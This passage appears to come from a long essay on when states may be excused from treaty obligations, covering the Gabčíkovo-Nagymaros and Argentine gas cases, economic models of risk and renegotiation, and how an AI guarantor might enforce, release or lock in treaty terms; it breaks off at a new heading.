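Two of the main grounds come from the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties and allow a state to end or suspend the treaty. The other three come from Articles 23 to 25 of the International Law Commission's *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (Centre for International Law, 2001). These excuse only a particular act and leave the treaty in force.

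| Ground | What the state must show | What defeats the plea | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossibility (Convention, Article 61) | Something indispensable for carrying out the treaty has gone for good | The state's own breach caused the loss | The river changes course and no longer reaches A |
| Fundamental change of circumstances (Convention, Article 62) | An unforeseen change has removed an essential basis of the parties' consent and radically transformed what they still have to do | The treaty fixes a boundary, or the state's own breach caused the change | The glaciers melt, and A could supply B only by pumping water over a mountain range |
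| Force majeure (Article 23) | An irresistible force or unforeseen event beyond the state's control makes performance materially impossible | The state caused the situation or accepted the risk | An earthquake jams the gates |
| Distress (Article 24) | The person acting has no other reasonable way to save their own life or the lives of people in their care | The state caused the situation, or the act is likely to create an equal or greater danger | An engineer shuts the gates to save her crew in the outlet tunnel |
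| Necessity (Article 25) | The act is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, and does not seriously impair an essential interest of the other states or the international community | The obligation rules out the plea, or the state contributed to the situation | A's capital is about to run out of drinking water |

If the impossibility is temporary, the state may only suspend the treaty. The Energy Charter's *Sunset Clause (Article 47 of the ECT) in relation to Article 62* says the rule on fundamental change is well established in customary law but applies only in exceptional circumstances. Under Article 26 of the Commission's scheme, none of the grounds excuses breaching a peremptory norm, so an emergency cannot justify genocide.

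Force majeure, distress and necessity differ in how much choice the state has. In force majeure it has none, as when a jammed gate prevents state A from complying. In distress it has a choice only in theory, as when an engineer could comply only by letting her crew drown. In necessity, the government deliberately protects its own interest at another state's expense, so the tests for necessity are strict.

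The Rainbow Warrior arbitration shows how narrowly a tribunal can apply these rules. In 1986 France agreed to keep two of its agents, who had helped sink a Greenpeace ship in New Zealand, on a Pacific atoll for three years. France took one home early for urgent medical treatment, and the other because she was pregnant and her father was dying. The tribunal accepted a plea of distress for the first removal but not the second. It also found that France should have sent the first agent back once the emergency was over.

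### The drought and the cracked dam

A's ordinary drought meets none of the five grounds for excuse. There is still water behind the dam, so A can perform. The parties could foresee a drought that comes one year in ten, and it makes a single release two and a half times as costly without transforming the treaty. None of the grounds depends on whether A would save more than B would lose. Under the default rules, the guarantor should therefore open the gates.

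If A's capital is running out of drinking water, A could argue necessity. The guarantor would need to know whether tankers or rationing could supply the city, since the plea fails if A has another lawful option, even one that costs more. It would also need to know whether A helped cause the shortage by emptying the reservoir in spring to sell electricity. Good records would help with both questions. The guarantor would then have to weigh the city's need for water against the harm to B's harvest, and the plea might fail if B's people depended on that harvest for food.

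The earthquake that cracked A's dam and drained its reservoir is a clearer case. Force majeure applies, so A has done nothing wrong. A still owes the agreed 500 if the clause covers every missed release, but not if it covers only wrongful ones. B might argue that force majeure doesn't apply because A accepted the risk of an earthquake by signing the clause. But the Commission expects a state's acceptance of such a risk to be unequivocal, so a clause that doesn't mention earthquakes would probably not be enough.

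### What a state may owe despite an excuse

An excuse under the Commission's scheme usually suspends a duty without ending it. Under Article 27, the duty returns as soon as the excuse ends, and returns in part if the excuse ends only in part. If the rains come in August and A can spare 40 units of water, it must release 40.

Article 27 also leaves open whether a state with a valid excuse should compensate others for their material losses, and it gives no rule for when payment is due. It allows for compensation because a state could otherwise protect itself and leave an innocent neighbour to bear the losses.

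An American court dealt with a similar problem in 1910. A crew had kept their ship tied to a dock during a storm, and the waves threw it against the dock, causing $500 of damage. The court agreed that the crew had been right to stay, but made the shipowner pay. By the same reasoning, A could keep water for its capital and pay B 100. The payment would be the same as in an efficient breach, but A would have committed no wrong, and B would have no right to retaliate. The argument for payment seems weaker when an earthquake has jammed the gates, because A has gained nothing at B's expense.

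### The Danube dams

The leading case, the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Gabcíkovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary/Slovakia)* (1997), also concerns a river. In 1977, Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build a system of dams on the Danube and to share the costs and electricity equally. A dam at Dunakiliti in Hungary would send most of the river into a canal on Czechoslovak territory, where a 720-megawatt power station at Gabčíkovo would run mainly during peak demand. A second dam, downstream at Nagymaros in Hungary, would even out the surges and generate another 158 megawatts.

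In February 1989, the two governments agreed to finish the project 15 months sooner. Three months later, after intense criticism at home, Hungary suspended work at Nagymaros, and it abandoned the dam there in October. By then the Gabčíkovo dam was about 85 per cent complete and the Dunakiliti dam about 90 per cent.

Hungary pleaded "ecological necessity". It feared that the old riverbed would receive only a trickle, that groundwater would fall across a large wetland, and that erosion below Nagymaros would damage the wells supplying two thirds of Budapest's water. But a committee of the Hungarian Academy of Sciences had reported that it didn't know enough about the risks to say for certain that the harm would happen. Slovakia, which took over Czechoslovakia's side of the case, replied that engineers could solve most of the problems, for instance by leaving more water in the old bed.

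The court accepted that necessity can excuse a breach, that a state's natural environment can be an essential interest, and even that a distant peril can be imminent if it is certain enough. Hungary still lost because the dangers were too uncertain in 1989, Hungary had other ways to respond to them, and it had helped to bring about the situation.

Czechoslovakia had meanwhile designed a replacement called Variant C. It built a new dam entirely on its own territory, about 10 kilometres upstream of Dunakiliti, and closed the river in October 1992, diverting between 80 and 90 per cent of the water along that stretch. Slovakia argued that Variant C was as close to the agreed project as it could build alone, that building it limited Slovakia's losses, and that the diversion could in any case be justified as a countermeasure.

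The court agreed that Hungary had broken the treaty first, but it found the diversion disproportionate. Czechoslovakia had taken control of a shared river and deprived Hungary of its right to an equitable and reasonable share of the water. The court reached this conclusion without comparing the two countries' financial losses. It also held that Czechoslovakia was entitled to build Variant C and acted unlawfully only by putting it into operation. A guarantor that had stopped the construction in 1991 would therefore have blocked a lawful act.

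Hungary had also announced in May 1992 that the treaty was over, and the court rejected each of its grounds:

- Necessity can excuse a breach but can't end a treaty. The most it can do is leave the treaty dormant for a time.
- Performance had not become impossible. The treaty allowed the two states to adjust the project for environmental reasons, and Hungary's own failure to build its part was the main obstacle to the joint investment.
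- The end of communism, lower expected profits and new environmental knowledge did not add up to a fundamental change. The politics had little to do with the treaty's purpose, and new knowledge about the environment was not completely unforeseen.
- Czechoslovakia's breach could not justify ending the treaty in May, because the diversion did not begin until October.

The International Court of Justice ruled that the treaty was still in force, that each state must compensate the other, and that the two must negotiate in good faith about how to carry out the treaty. They had to run the remaining dam jointly unless they agreed otherwise. The court saw no point in building Nagymaros, since both sides had given up on peak-time operation, and it suggested that they cancel their claims for compensation as part of an overall settlement. In 1998 Slovakia asked for a further judgment on how to carry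 out the first, but withdrew the request in 2017.

An AI with a good model of the river might have settled whether Budapest's wells were in danger, which would have made the necessity ruling much easier. But the AI would still have had to choose between enforcing a treaty for a dam neither government wanted and redesigning the project itself. The court avoided that choice by leaving the two governments to resolve the problem.

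### Argentina's crisis before two tribunals

Two tribunals disagreed about whether the same economic crisis excused Argentina. In the 1990s, when the law fixed the peso at one dollar, Argentina attracted foreign investors to its gas industry by letting companies set their charges in dollars and raise them in line with American prices. At the end of 2001 the economy collapsed. The government restricted bank withdrawals, dozens of people died in riots, and the country went through several presidents in two weeks. In January 2002 Argentina ended the peso's link to the dollar and converted the gas charges into pesos at the old rate, and the peso soon lost more than two thirds of its value.

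CMS and LG&E, two American companies with shares in Argentine gas businesses, brought separate claims against Argentina under its investment treaty with the United States. Both tribunals found that Argentina had broken its obligations. Argentina relied on necessity under customary law and on Article XI of the treaty, which allowed measures necessary for public order or essential security interests.

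| Question | CMS (2005) | LG&E (2006) |
|---|---|---|
| How serious was the crisis? | Severe, but short of total economic and social collapse | Serious enough to threaten Argentina's essential interests |
| Did Argentina have another way to respond? | Yes, other policies were available | No, it needed a broad emergency programme |
| Had Argentina contributed? | Yes, its policies over many years had done so substantially | The investors had not proved that it had |
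| How does Article XI work? | It requires the conditions for necessity in customary law | It is a defence of its own, which customary law supports |
| Who bears the loss from the crisis? | Argentina | The investors, from 1 December 2001 to 26 April 2003 |

The tribunals disagreed over "the only way" largely because they asked different questions. The CMS tribunal asked whether Argentina could have followed some other policy. Economists disagreed about which policy was best, so the tribunal could hardly conclude that only one existed. The LG&E tribunal asked whether the government needed an emergency programme of this general kind, and accepted that the details could have been different.

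The tribunals also disagreed about who had to prove that Argentina had contributed to its own crisis. In CMS, the evidence of bad policy counted against Argentina, while in LG&E the investors had to prove the contribution and failed to do so. An AI that knew the whole history of Argentina's economy could estimate how much each government had contributed, but it would still need to decide how large a contribution should defeat the plea.

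CMS won $133.2 million plus interest. LG&E won $57.4 million, because Argentina had kept charges down after the emergency ended. In 2007 a committee reviewing the CMS award found that the tribunal had misread Article XI. If Article XI applies, there is no breach, whereas necessity matters only after a tribunal has found one. The committee thought this was a serious error but had no power to overturn the award on that ground. The choice of arbitrators doesn't easily explain the difference between the rulings, since Francisco Rezek, who had been a judge in the Danube case, sat on both tribunals.

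### Who can best bear the risk

In 1977, Richard Posner and Andrew Rosenfield proposed a different, economic test for who should bear the loss. They argued that it should fall on the party better able to prevent the event. If neither could have prevented it at a reasonable cost, the loss should fall on the better insurer, meaning the party who can more easily estimate how likely the event is and how much harm it would do, and who can buy insurance or spread the risk more cheaply.

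Suppose that in one summer out of ten, A's reservoir is too low to release any water, and B loses 100. B could build storage ponds for 4 a year, which would cut its loss in those summers to 30. A could enlarge its reservoir so that it always had enough water. The table shows the average yearly cost to the two states together, assuming that they make no further deal.

| Total yearly cost to A of a larger reservoir | A must compensate B | The dry summer excuses A |
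|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 7 |

If enlarging the reservoir costs 12, A would rather pay B an average of 10 in compensation. B expects full compensation, so it has no reason to build ponds. Excusing A gives B a reason to build them, which lowers the total cost to 7. If enlarging the reservoir costs only 5, requiring compensation is better because it leads A to enlarge the reservoir.

This test has little to do with fault, and it could excuse A in one valley and not in the next. It also requires a lot of information, and Alan Sykes argued in 1990 that courts seldom know enough to tell when excusing a party is efficient. A guarantor that knew the price of both ponds and reservoirs could do better. But under the Commission's rules, the excuse depends on whether A caused the problem or accepted the risk, not on who could have prevented the loss most cheaply. A guarantor using the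 economic test would therefore be changing the law unless A and B had adopted that test.

### Escape clauses

States can also write the excuse into the agreement through an escape clause, which lets a party temporarily suspend its obligations when stated conditions are met. Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner argued in 2001 that such clauses make trade agreements easier to reach and help them last, because governments can't predict how much pressure for protection they will face at home. In their model, governments must face a penalty for using the clause, because otherwise they would use it all the time.

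Suppose two states cut tariffs deeply, and each gains 10 a year as long as both keep the cuts. One year in ten, imports surge into one of the states, and its government loses 60 if it keeps the cuts. In an ordinary year, that government could gain 15 in political support by suspending them. Suspending the cuts in either kind of year deprives both states of that year's gain of 10.

With no escape clause and no guarantor, the first surge in either state ends the treaty. Surges happen independently in the two states, so the treaty lasts about five years on average. Suppose instead that a state can suspend the cuts for a year if it pays the other state 10. In an ordinary year, it would gain 15 and lose 20 by suspending, so it continues the cuts. In a surge year, it would still lose 20 but avoid a loss of 60, so it suspends them. Neither state leaves the treaty, and each gains about 8 a year on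 average, since the payments between them cancel out over time.

A guarantor could preserve the treaty without an escape clause by forcing both states to comply. Each would then gain 10 a year and lose 60 every tenth year, for an average gain of 4 a year. The escape clause is therefore worth having even under perfect enforcement. It also makes deep cuts more attractive at the start, because a government that knew it could never suspend them might agree only to shallow ones.

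A WTO clause lets members temporarily restrict imports if a surge seriously injures a domestic industry, but the surge must result from unforeseen developments. The United States relied on this clause when it raised steel tariffs in 2002. It lost the resulting case, partly because its officials had not adequately explained what had been unforeseen.

### How advanced AI would change the tests

Article 62 of the Vienna Convention covers only changes that the parties did not foresee, and advanced AI could make that requirement much harder to meet. AI advisers might give A's negotiators a list of 10,000 possible disasters, each with a one in 100,000 chance of happening in any year. If being on the list counts as having been foreseen, A could hardly ever plead a fundamental change. Yet if the disasters are independent, at least one of them will happen in about one year in ten. A and B might foresee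 every disaster on the list and still sensibly decide that none justified adding a clause to the treaty.

It is fairer to ask whether the parties took the event into account when they set the terms. A one in ten chance of drought should affect the price of the water, but a one in 100,000 chance of a landslide probably shouldn't. AI negotiators could also write many more clauses than human diplomats have time for, which would leave fewer events for excuses to cover.

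Better technology would narrow the other grounds too. If machines can repair a cracked dam in a week or desalinate enough seawater for B's farms, far fewer events would make performance impossible. Necessity might disappear almost entirely. An AI searching a million economic policies would probably find one that would have protected both Argentina's people and the gas companies. On the CMS tribunal's approach, that would defeat the plea, even if no minister could have found the policy during a week of riots. The guarantor would do better to ask what a government could reasonably have known and done at the time, though if every government has an excellent AI adviser, the two tests may give much the same results.

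### The bargain the parties never made

If the treaty has a gap, the guarantor might estimate what A and B would have agreed to if they had thought about droughts. Economists often defend excuses as terms that sensible parties would have chosen. An AI that had read every treaty and every record of the negotiations might make a much better estimate than a judge.

The water treaty shows the main difficulty, which is that the guarantor would have to set a price the parties never negotiated. Excusing A in droughts would save it 150 one year in ten, an average of 15 a year, and cost B an average of 10 a year. Both would therefore have gained from a drought clause combined with a price cut of between 10 and 15 a year. But B has paid the full price. If the guarantor now excuses A and does nothing else, A gets the benefit of the clause and B gets no price cut. To enforce the whole bargain, the guarantor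 must also set the cut, and the figures don't determine whether it should be 11 or 14. The size of the cut would have depended on how patient each government was and how much it needed the deal.

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to this kind of reasoning in general, writing that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". If A would have agreed to a term, that is a reason to think the term was in A's interest, but it doesn't show that A accepted it.

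Gaps also have different causes. If nobody thought about droughts, an estimate may be the closest the guarantor can get to the parties' wishes. But if A and B argued about droughts for a month, failed to agree and signed anyway, the guarantor would be imposing a settlement that both had refused. The record of the talks will often show which of these happened.

The parties could make the estimate more legitimate by authorising it in the treaty. Before they sign, the guarantor could tell them how it would decide a few hundred likely cases and let them change any decisions they disliked. Their consent would then be real for those cases and fairly informed for similar ones. Without this authorisation, a guarantor that enforces its own estimate replaces the parties' agreement with a better-designed one.

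### Mistakes at the time of signing

All these grounds concern events after the signing, but a treaty can also rest on a mistake from the start. Suppose A's surveyors overestimated the reservoir's capacity by half, and both states relied on their figure. A then promised water it never had, even though nothing has changed since the signing.

Article 48 of the Vienna Convention lets a state withdraw its consent to a treaty if it was wrong about a fact that it assumed to exist when it signed and that was an essential basis of its consent. It can't do so if it contributed to the error or should have noticed it. The International Court of Justice applied the same principle in 1962, when it held that Thailand could not dispute a map of its border with Cambodia after accepting the map for decades. In the water example, B could reply that A's own surveyors made the mistake.

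Ending a treaty because circumstances have changed does not affect past performance. But if an error makes the treaty void, each side may ask the other to restore, as far as possible, the position that would have existed without the treaty. B might then get back several years of payments.

In some cases, the same evidence, such as three dry summers, could indicate either a mistake or a change in circumstances. If droughts have always come one year in three, the parties were mistaken about the climate. If droughts used to come one year in ten and then became more common, the circumstances changed.

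### Telling mistake from regret

Domestic courts also have a doctrine of unconscionability, which releases people from contracts that are grossly unfair, usually because one side had no real choice or didn't understand the terms. Treaty law has no general equivalent. Moorhouse's essay for Forethought proposes a much broader rule for deals made before an intelligence explosion, under which an impartial body could void a deal if at least one party seriously misjudged its terms, given what was knowable at the time. Courts today don't void contracts for poor judgment alone, and Moorhouse calls his grounds more "expansive and opinionated". He thinks they might become workable because society will be learning quickly and AI could help judges weigh claims.

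He also identifies the central problem of separating a real mistake from regret about the result. A person who insures a house that never burns down has lost money but made no mistake. In Moorhouse's example, the United States and China share 10,000 units equally instead of racing for them at even odds. The country that would have won the race will eventually regret the deal, even though it was excellent for both when they signed.

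On Moorhouse's assumptions, an even split is worthwhile for any power whose chance of winning is below about 92 per cent. A judge can compare this threshold with the American chance of winning, as estimated from the evidence available at signing. If that chance was 60 per cent, the United States merely regrets the deal. If it was 99 per cent, signing was a mistake, because the gamble was worth more than 9,000 units.

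The 92 per cent figure depends on how much a government values extra resources. Moorhouse assumes that it values each tenfold increase equally, so going from 100 units to 1,000 is as good as going from 1,000 to 10,000. A government that valued every unit equally should have refused an even split whenever its chance of winning was above 50 per cent. The judge therefore has to decide what the government wanted, or should have wanted, to find a mistake. Moorhouse worries that people will make deals based on moral errors they later recognise. A future AI model that voided a treaty for that reason would be acting on its own view of what is good.

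Hindsight makes this harder because only the power that would have won will ask to void the deal, and it will have a strong incentive to exaggerate what it could have known. The parties could seal the evidence when they sign and show the judge only that evidence, although the judge may know the outcome anyway. Suppose the judge wrongly voids the deal 20 per cent of the time, and the race then goes ahead. At signing, each power's prospects would be worth the same as a guaranteed 2,300 units, instead of 5,000. That is still far more than the 100 they would be worth with no deal. But when the judge makes this error, the losing power gets 1 unit instead of 5,000, and a later correction is unlikely to restore its share.

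Moorhouse suggests that capping the size of early deals may be more robust, for example by letting no individual stake more than 10 per cent of their eventual claim on future resources. If the two powers shared only 10 per cent of the total, the loser would have 500 units and the winner 9,500. On his assumptions, each power would value that deal at signing as highly as about 2,200 guaranteed units. The cap would save nearly as much of the deal's value as the fallible judge, and nobody would have to decide whether a government had been wise. However, the guarantor would have to protect the loser's 500 units from a neighbour with 19 times as much.

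## Renegotiation, waiver and release

Even when no excuse applies, B can free A from its duty to release the water. If A owes the water only to B, and B would rather have a payment, a guarantor that opened the gates anyway would be enforcing something neither state wants. The two states created the duty by agreeing to it, and a later agreement between them has as much authority as the first. But the guarantor has to know whose agreement counts, and some commitments are useful only if the parties can't undo them.

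### Ending a treaty by consent

Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty can end as its text provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. The International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966), from which the Convention developed, explain that the parties can always end a treaty together, whatever it says about its duration. All of them must agree because each loses all its rights under the treaty. The agreement to end it doesn't have to be as formal as the original, so an exchange of letters could end a treaty that two parliaments had ratified. A guarantor would probably want a stricter form, so that it didn't have to decide whether a remark at a summit counted as a release.

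Ending a treaty normally cancels only future duties. If A owes B 100 for water it withheld last year, A still owes the money after the treaty ends, unless B waives the claim. B can also lose a claim by behaving as if it had given it up, but tribunals are reluctant to conclude that this has happened. In 1992 the International Court of Justice let Nauru pursue a claim against Australia over land damaged by phosphate mining. Nauru had sued 21 years after independence, but it had never clearly waived the claim. A guarantor shouldn't treat a party's silence over one summer as a waiver.

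Two members of a larger treaty may want to change its terms only between themselves. Article 41 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows this if their treaty provides for it. If their treaty neither provides for nor forbids it, the change must leave the other members' rights and duties unaffected, and it must not undermine the purpose of the treaty as a whole. The two states normally have to notify the others. For example, two members of a trade agreement could simplify the customs forms they use with each other. Two members of a missile ban couldn't agree to let each other build ten missiles, because that would undermine the ban's purpose.

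### A third state that relied on the water

Suppose a third state, C, lies downstream of B and has built a power station that runs on water draining from B's fields. In a drought, A and B agree that A can keep the water. They gain 50 between them, but C loses electricity worth 80, so the three states are 30 worse off in total.

C can't stop this merely because it relied on the water. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty gives an outside state a right only if the parties intended it to and the state accepts, which the law presumes. Under Article 37, the parties need that state's consent to revoke the right if they meant it to be irrevocable. The Commission considered protecting outside states still entitled to join a treaty by requiring two thirds of the states that had adopted the text to approve its termination during the first few years, but dropped the idea as an unnecessary complication.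 So if the water treaty doesn't mention C, the guarantor needs only the consent of A and B. C may still have a claim under the general law on shared rivers, which continues to apply after the treaty ends.

If A and B needed C's consent, they would have to pay it at least 80 to cover its loss. They would gain only 50 from the release, so they would abandon it. If C's loss were only 30, they could pay it 40 and still gain 10. If they don't need C's consent, C can offer them between 50 and 80 to keep the water flowing.

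But letting A and B ignore C would invite abuse. In a normal year, A saves 60 by keeping the water and B loses 100, so they have no reason of their own to agree on a release. They could still announce a release and wait for C to pay them up to 80 to cancel it. Giving a veto to everyone who relied on the water would let fishing companies, insurers and towns along the river each hold out for a payment. A reasonable compromise would give a veto only to states that the treaty names as beneficiaries, and give other affected states notice and time to negotiate. The guarantor's founders would have to adopt such a rule, because the Convention doesn't contain it.

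### Penalties that both sides want to cancel

A penalty may not deter a breach if the parties can agree to cancel it afterwards. Suppose A and B agree that if A withholds the water, the guarantor will stop all trade between them for a year, and each would lose 60. A would gain 50 by withholding the water, so the trade ban would deter A if it were certain to be carried out. But once A has withheld the water, both states would be better off cancelling the ban. If they split the benefit of cancelling it equally, each avoids its loss of 60 and neither pays the other. A foresees this, so it withholds the water.

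In general, if A and B cancel the penalty and split the benefit equally, A pays B (*a* − *b*)/2, where *a* and *b* are what the penalty would cost each of them. With costs of 60 and 20, A would pay only 20. To deter A from taking its gain of 50, the penalty would have to cost A over 100 more than it costs B.

Economists call an arrangement renegotiation-proof if, whatever happens, the parties will never all prefer to replace what it prescribes next. A fine of 60 that A pays to B passes this test because B would lose money by cancelling it. The same idea applies to long relationships without an enforcer. After a breach, the offender can win back cooperation by performing for a while without getting anything in return. The victim has no wish to cut this period short because it benefits from the offender's performance.

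The parties could also tell the guarantor to ignore any request to cancel a penalty. This matters most for a treaty of mutual retaliation, because after an attack both governments might prefer a large payment to a second round of destruction.

### Investments that depend on later bargaining

Renegotiation can also discourage useful investments. *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* (Moore and Hart, 1988) starts from the fact that parties often can't describe future conditions well enough for a court to verify which have occurred. The parties can write a procedure for revising the contract, but it is of limited help because they can always agree to replace the contract.

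Suppose B could spend 30 on irrigation channels that would make a summer's water worth 40 more. The channels help only if A releases the water in the right week, which depends on the weather, but the treaty sets a fixed date, so B has to negotiate the timing each summer. If the two states split the extra 40 equally, B would get 20 after spending 30, so it doesn't build the channels, even though they would produce a net gain of 10. This is the hold-up problem again, and it can occur without either state breaking a promise.

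A guarantor with moisture sensors in B's fields could enforce a clause requiring A to release the water when the soil is driest. Better verification would solve this case, but it would not help if neither state had thought of the relevant condition when they signed.

Another solution is to set rules for renegotiation in the contract. Aghion, Dewatripont and Rey (1994) showed in *Renegotiation Design With Unverifiable Information* that a contract can restore good incentives by fixing what happens if talks fail and giving one side all the bargaining power. If only B may propose a new date, and A must accept it or release the water on the old one, B can keep nearly all of the extra 40, so it will build the channels. The guarantor would have to refuse any deal the two states make outside this procedure, because otherwise A could hold out for one.

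### Renegotiating trade agreements

States often compensate each other through concessions, and the recipient gains less than the giver loses. Suppose A owes B water during a drought. A would save 150 by keeping the water, and B would lose 100. A can compensate B by opening its market to B's exporters, but they gain only 60 for every 100 A loses politically. A would have to give up about 167 to make up for B's loss, which is more than it saves, so the release fails even though both governments are negotiating honestly. If the exporters gained 70, A would have to give up about 143, and a deal would just be possible.

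*Optimal Design of Trade Agreements in the Presence of Renegotiation* (Maggi and Staiger, 2011) includes this waste in a model. Two governments sign a trade agreement, later learn how much free trade is worth to them, and can then renegotiate. The agreement may require a government that wants to restrict trade either to get the other's consent (a property rule) or to pay the other government (a liability rule). A property rule is better when the governments are fairly sure at the start what free trade will be worth, and a liability rule is better when they are very unsure.

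The published version of *Optimal Design of Trade Agreements in the Presence of Renegotiation* (2015) adds that unequal bargaining power favours a property rule, as does a higher cost of renegotiating. This reverses the usual advice, which follows from Calabresi and Melamed's park example, to use a liability rule when bargaining is difficult. The advice is reversed because governments in the model never renegotiate a well-chosen property rule, so the cost of renegotiating counts only against liability rules. When governments do renegotiate, they always agree to freer trade.

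Under different assumptions, Beshkar (2016), in *Arbitration and Renegotiation in Trade Agreements*, finds that a state that escapes its obligations should owe damages only up to an amount that an arbitrator sets, and that a property rule is not the best way to allow escape. A guarantor therefore can't take a general default from this literature, because the choice depends on how uncertain the parties are, how unequal they are and how well they can pay each other.

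### The nobleman's wife

Can a party prevent its own later release? The philosopher Derek Parfit described a young Russian nobleman who expects to inherit large estates. He is a socialist and wants to give the land to the peasants, but he fears losing his ideals as he grows older. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse, even if he later begs her. In middle age he changes his mind and asks her to let him keep the land.

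Normally, a person who has received a promise can release the one who made it. The wife made her promise to her husband, who is now asking her to forget it. But when he was young, he told her to regard him as a different person if he lost his ideals. Parfit thought she could reasonably feel bound to the young man. If she is, her middle-aged husband cannot release her, and neither can anyone else, because the young man will never return.

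International law supports the middle-aged man. A state remains the same legal person when its values change, and under the Commission's rule the parties can always agree to end a treaty, even if a clause forbids it. But unlike the wife, who can only refuse her consent, a guarantor could control the gates. If A and B built it to ignore every later request, they would still be legally free to end the treaty but would have no practical way to do so.

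A government has good reason to want such a guarantor if it knows that its successors will be strongly tempted to let missiles back into a demilitarised zone. But the nobleman may have been wrong at 25, and his wife can't tell from his request alone whether he has become selfish or wiser. A guarantor would have the same difficulty and would need its own view of what is good to resolve it. It could avoid that judgment by requiring A and B to ask twice, several years apart and under different governments. The delay would stop a release that one government wanted in a panic, while still allowing one that both countries had wanted for a long time.

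### Who can speak for a state

Parfit's puzzle becomes more practical after a revolution. In 1917 Federico Tinoco seized power in Costa Rica, and he fell two years later. The next government cancelled his contracts, and Britain, which had never recognised Tinoco, brought claims for a British oil company and a Canadian bank. William Howard Taft, the American chief justice, heard the case as sole arbitrator. He ruled in 1923 that Tinoco's government had been able to bind Costa Rica because it really controlled the country, however it had come to power. (He rejected the claims on other grounds.)

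This test suits a guarantor without a mandate to make policy, because control is a question of fact, but it also rewards coups. Colonels who held B's capital for a few months could sell A a permanent release and move the money abroad. If A had bribed them, the Vienna Convention would let a later government of B challenge the agreement, but it helps B less if the colonels merely struck a bad deal. The guarantor could treat a new government as bound by all the state's old duties immediately, but wait some years before letting it permanently give up the state's rights.

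States can also break up. The Soviet Union signed the START treaty on nuclear weapons with the United States in July 1991 and ceased to exist in December. The next year, Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan took over its obligations, so a treaty that two states could have ended together now had five parties. A guarantor would need a rule for this before a state broke up, because afterwards each new state would have an interest in which rule was chosen.

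### Release under pressure

When a guarantor makes breach impossible, the other party's consent becomes more valuable to a state that wants to escape a commitment. If A can't shut the gates, it can cut off B's electricity until B agrees to release A from the commitment. A release that A and B agree in writing is itself a treaty, so the rule on coerced treaties protects B, but only against unlawful force, which doesn't include a power cut. If A did use unlawful force, B keeps that protection even after going along with the release for years. B could lose its protection that way if it had signed because of fraud or a mistake.

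B could protect itself by making it harder to consent to a release. If its constitution required a referendum to give up the water, A would gain less by threatening B's ministers. Suppose that each year there is a 10 per cent chance that A will force a release that costs B 100. Barring all releases would save B an average of 10 a year, but it would also prevent the voluntary deals in droughts, which bring B an average gain of 2.5 a year at the earlier price of 125. B would therefore accept the bar, though A might want something in return. This is a better argument for the wife's promise than the one the nobleman gave, because it doesn't depend on his younger self being right.

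### Terms that outlast everyone who agreed to them

An AI guarantor could keep enforcing a commitment long after human enforcers would have retired, died or changed their minds. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that AI able to do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person would make it possible to keep an institution faithful to almost any set of goals for millions of years. The institution could store its goals in many places and use error correction to keep small faults from accumulating. For hard questions, it could start a fresh copy of the original AI, whose views would have had no chance to drift. It would also need enough military power to defend itself, which the largest states could jointly provide. One use the paper describes is enforcing compromises between rival states. The paper accepts that nobody yet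 knows how to give AI the intended goals reliably, and it argues only that such stability is feasible, not that it is likely or desirable.

Governments have mostly changed because of invasion, new technology, coups, or the ageing and death of leaders. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks leadership succession was by far the main source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China, but Anders Sandberg, a researcher on long-term risks, estimated that dictators would stay in power only about four years longer on average if they didn't age. An AI guarantor could remove several of these sources of change at once, at least for the terms it enforced.

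Requiring every party's consent might make a treaty too hard to change. Suppose 190 states sign a treaty, and a century later each is 99 per cent likely to favour ending it. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all of them will agree is only about 15 per cent. One government that benefits from the old terms could keep everyone else bound forever. Humans enforcing such a treaty would eventually ignore it, but an AI guarantor would keep enforcing it.

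A guarantor that asked a fresh, unchanged copy what the founders had meant would freeze the treaty's meaning at the date of signing. International law lets that meaning develop, because interpretation takes account of what the parties later agree the treaty means and how they apply it. A and B might have worked for fifty years on the understanding that the release is smaller in dry summers, and then find that the guarantor disagrees with both of them.

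*AGI and Lock-in* suggests that an institution could resist all change except the few kinds its founders endorse, such as change through democratic votes or moral reflection. A treaty's guarantor could similarly refuse to tolerate any breach but always accept a proper release. A very long treaty might also let a large majority of its members end it after fifty years, so that one state couldn't block the rest. The founders would have to decide how large that majority should be, and whether it could take away a right that a small state had relied on for its safety.

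### Staged deals and the race before expiry

States can also limit how long a mistake will last. In his essay for Forethought, Moorhouse suggests that the United States and China could first divide only the resources they expect to use within about 20 years, and commit to negotiating over the rest near the end of that period. Each would then lose less if it had misunderstood its AI advisers or its values changed. He points to the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which provided for a review after 30 years. The signatories didn't know how valuable Antarctica's resources would be, and he thinks the review clause may have made the treaty possible.

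Moorhouse also recognizes the main objection, that the new terms will reflect the parties' power when they renegotiate. A state that has pulled ahead by year 20 can demand most of what remains, so the deal loses much of the insurance that made it attractive. Both states also have a reason to build up their strength before the deadline, and the first deal may collapse as they do.

In a simple model of such a race, A and B will divide 100 when their treaty expires, and each will get a share equal to its share of their total spending on armaments. If B spends *y*, A chooses *x* to maximise 100*x*/(*x* + *y*) − *x*. When both do this, each spends 25. They still divide the 100 equally, but each has only 25 left after paying for its weapons. Even a guarantor that enforced the treaty perfectly wouldn't prevent this unless the treaty limited spending on armaments.

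The Antarctic Treaty avoids much of the problem because its terms continue unless the states change them. After 30 years, any state with a vote on Antarctic affairs could call a conference to review the treaty, but none has. Instead, these states agreed in 1991 to ban mining. If the old terms continue by default, a stronger state gains less by racing, because the weaker one can refuse new terms and keep what it has. The drawback is that a bad treaty also continues.

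In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) warns that if companies expect a limit on training to end on a known date, they can spend the preceding months preparing to expand and can concentrate their lobbying on the renewal decision. He nevertheless recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for safely relaxing the limit. If the states couldn't agree on those conditions, they could extend the term by two years or end the agreement. With a guarantor, the states could make continuation the default, so a government that wanted to end the limit would have to persuade the others instead of waiting for it to expire.

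### Leaving without consent

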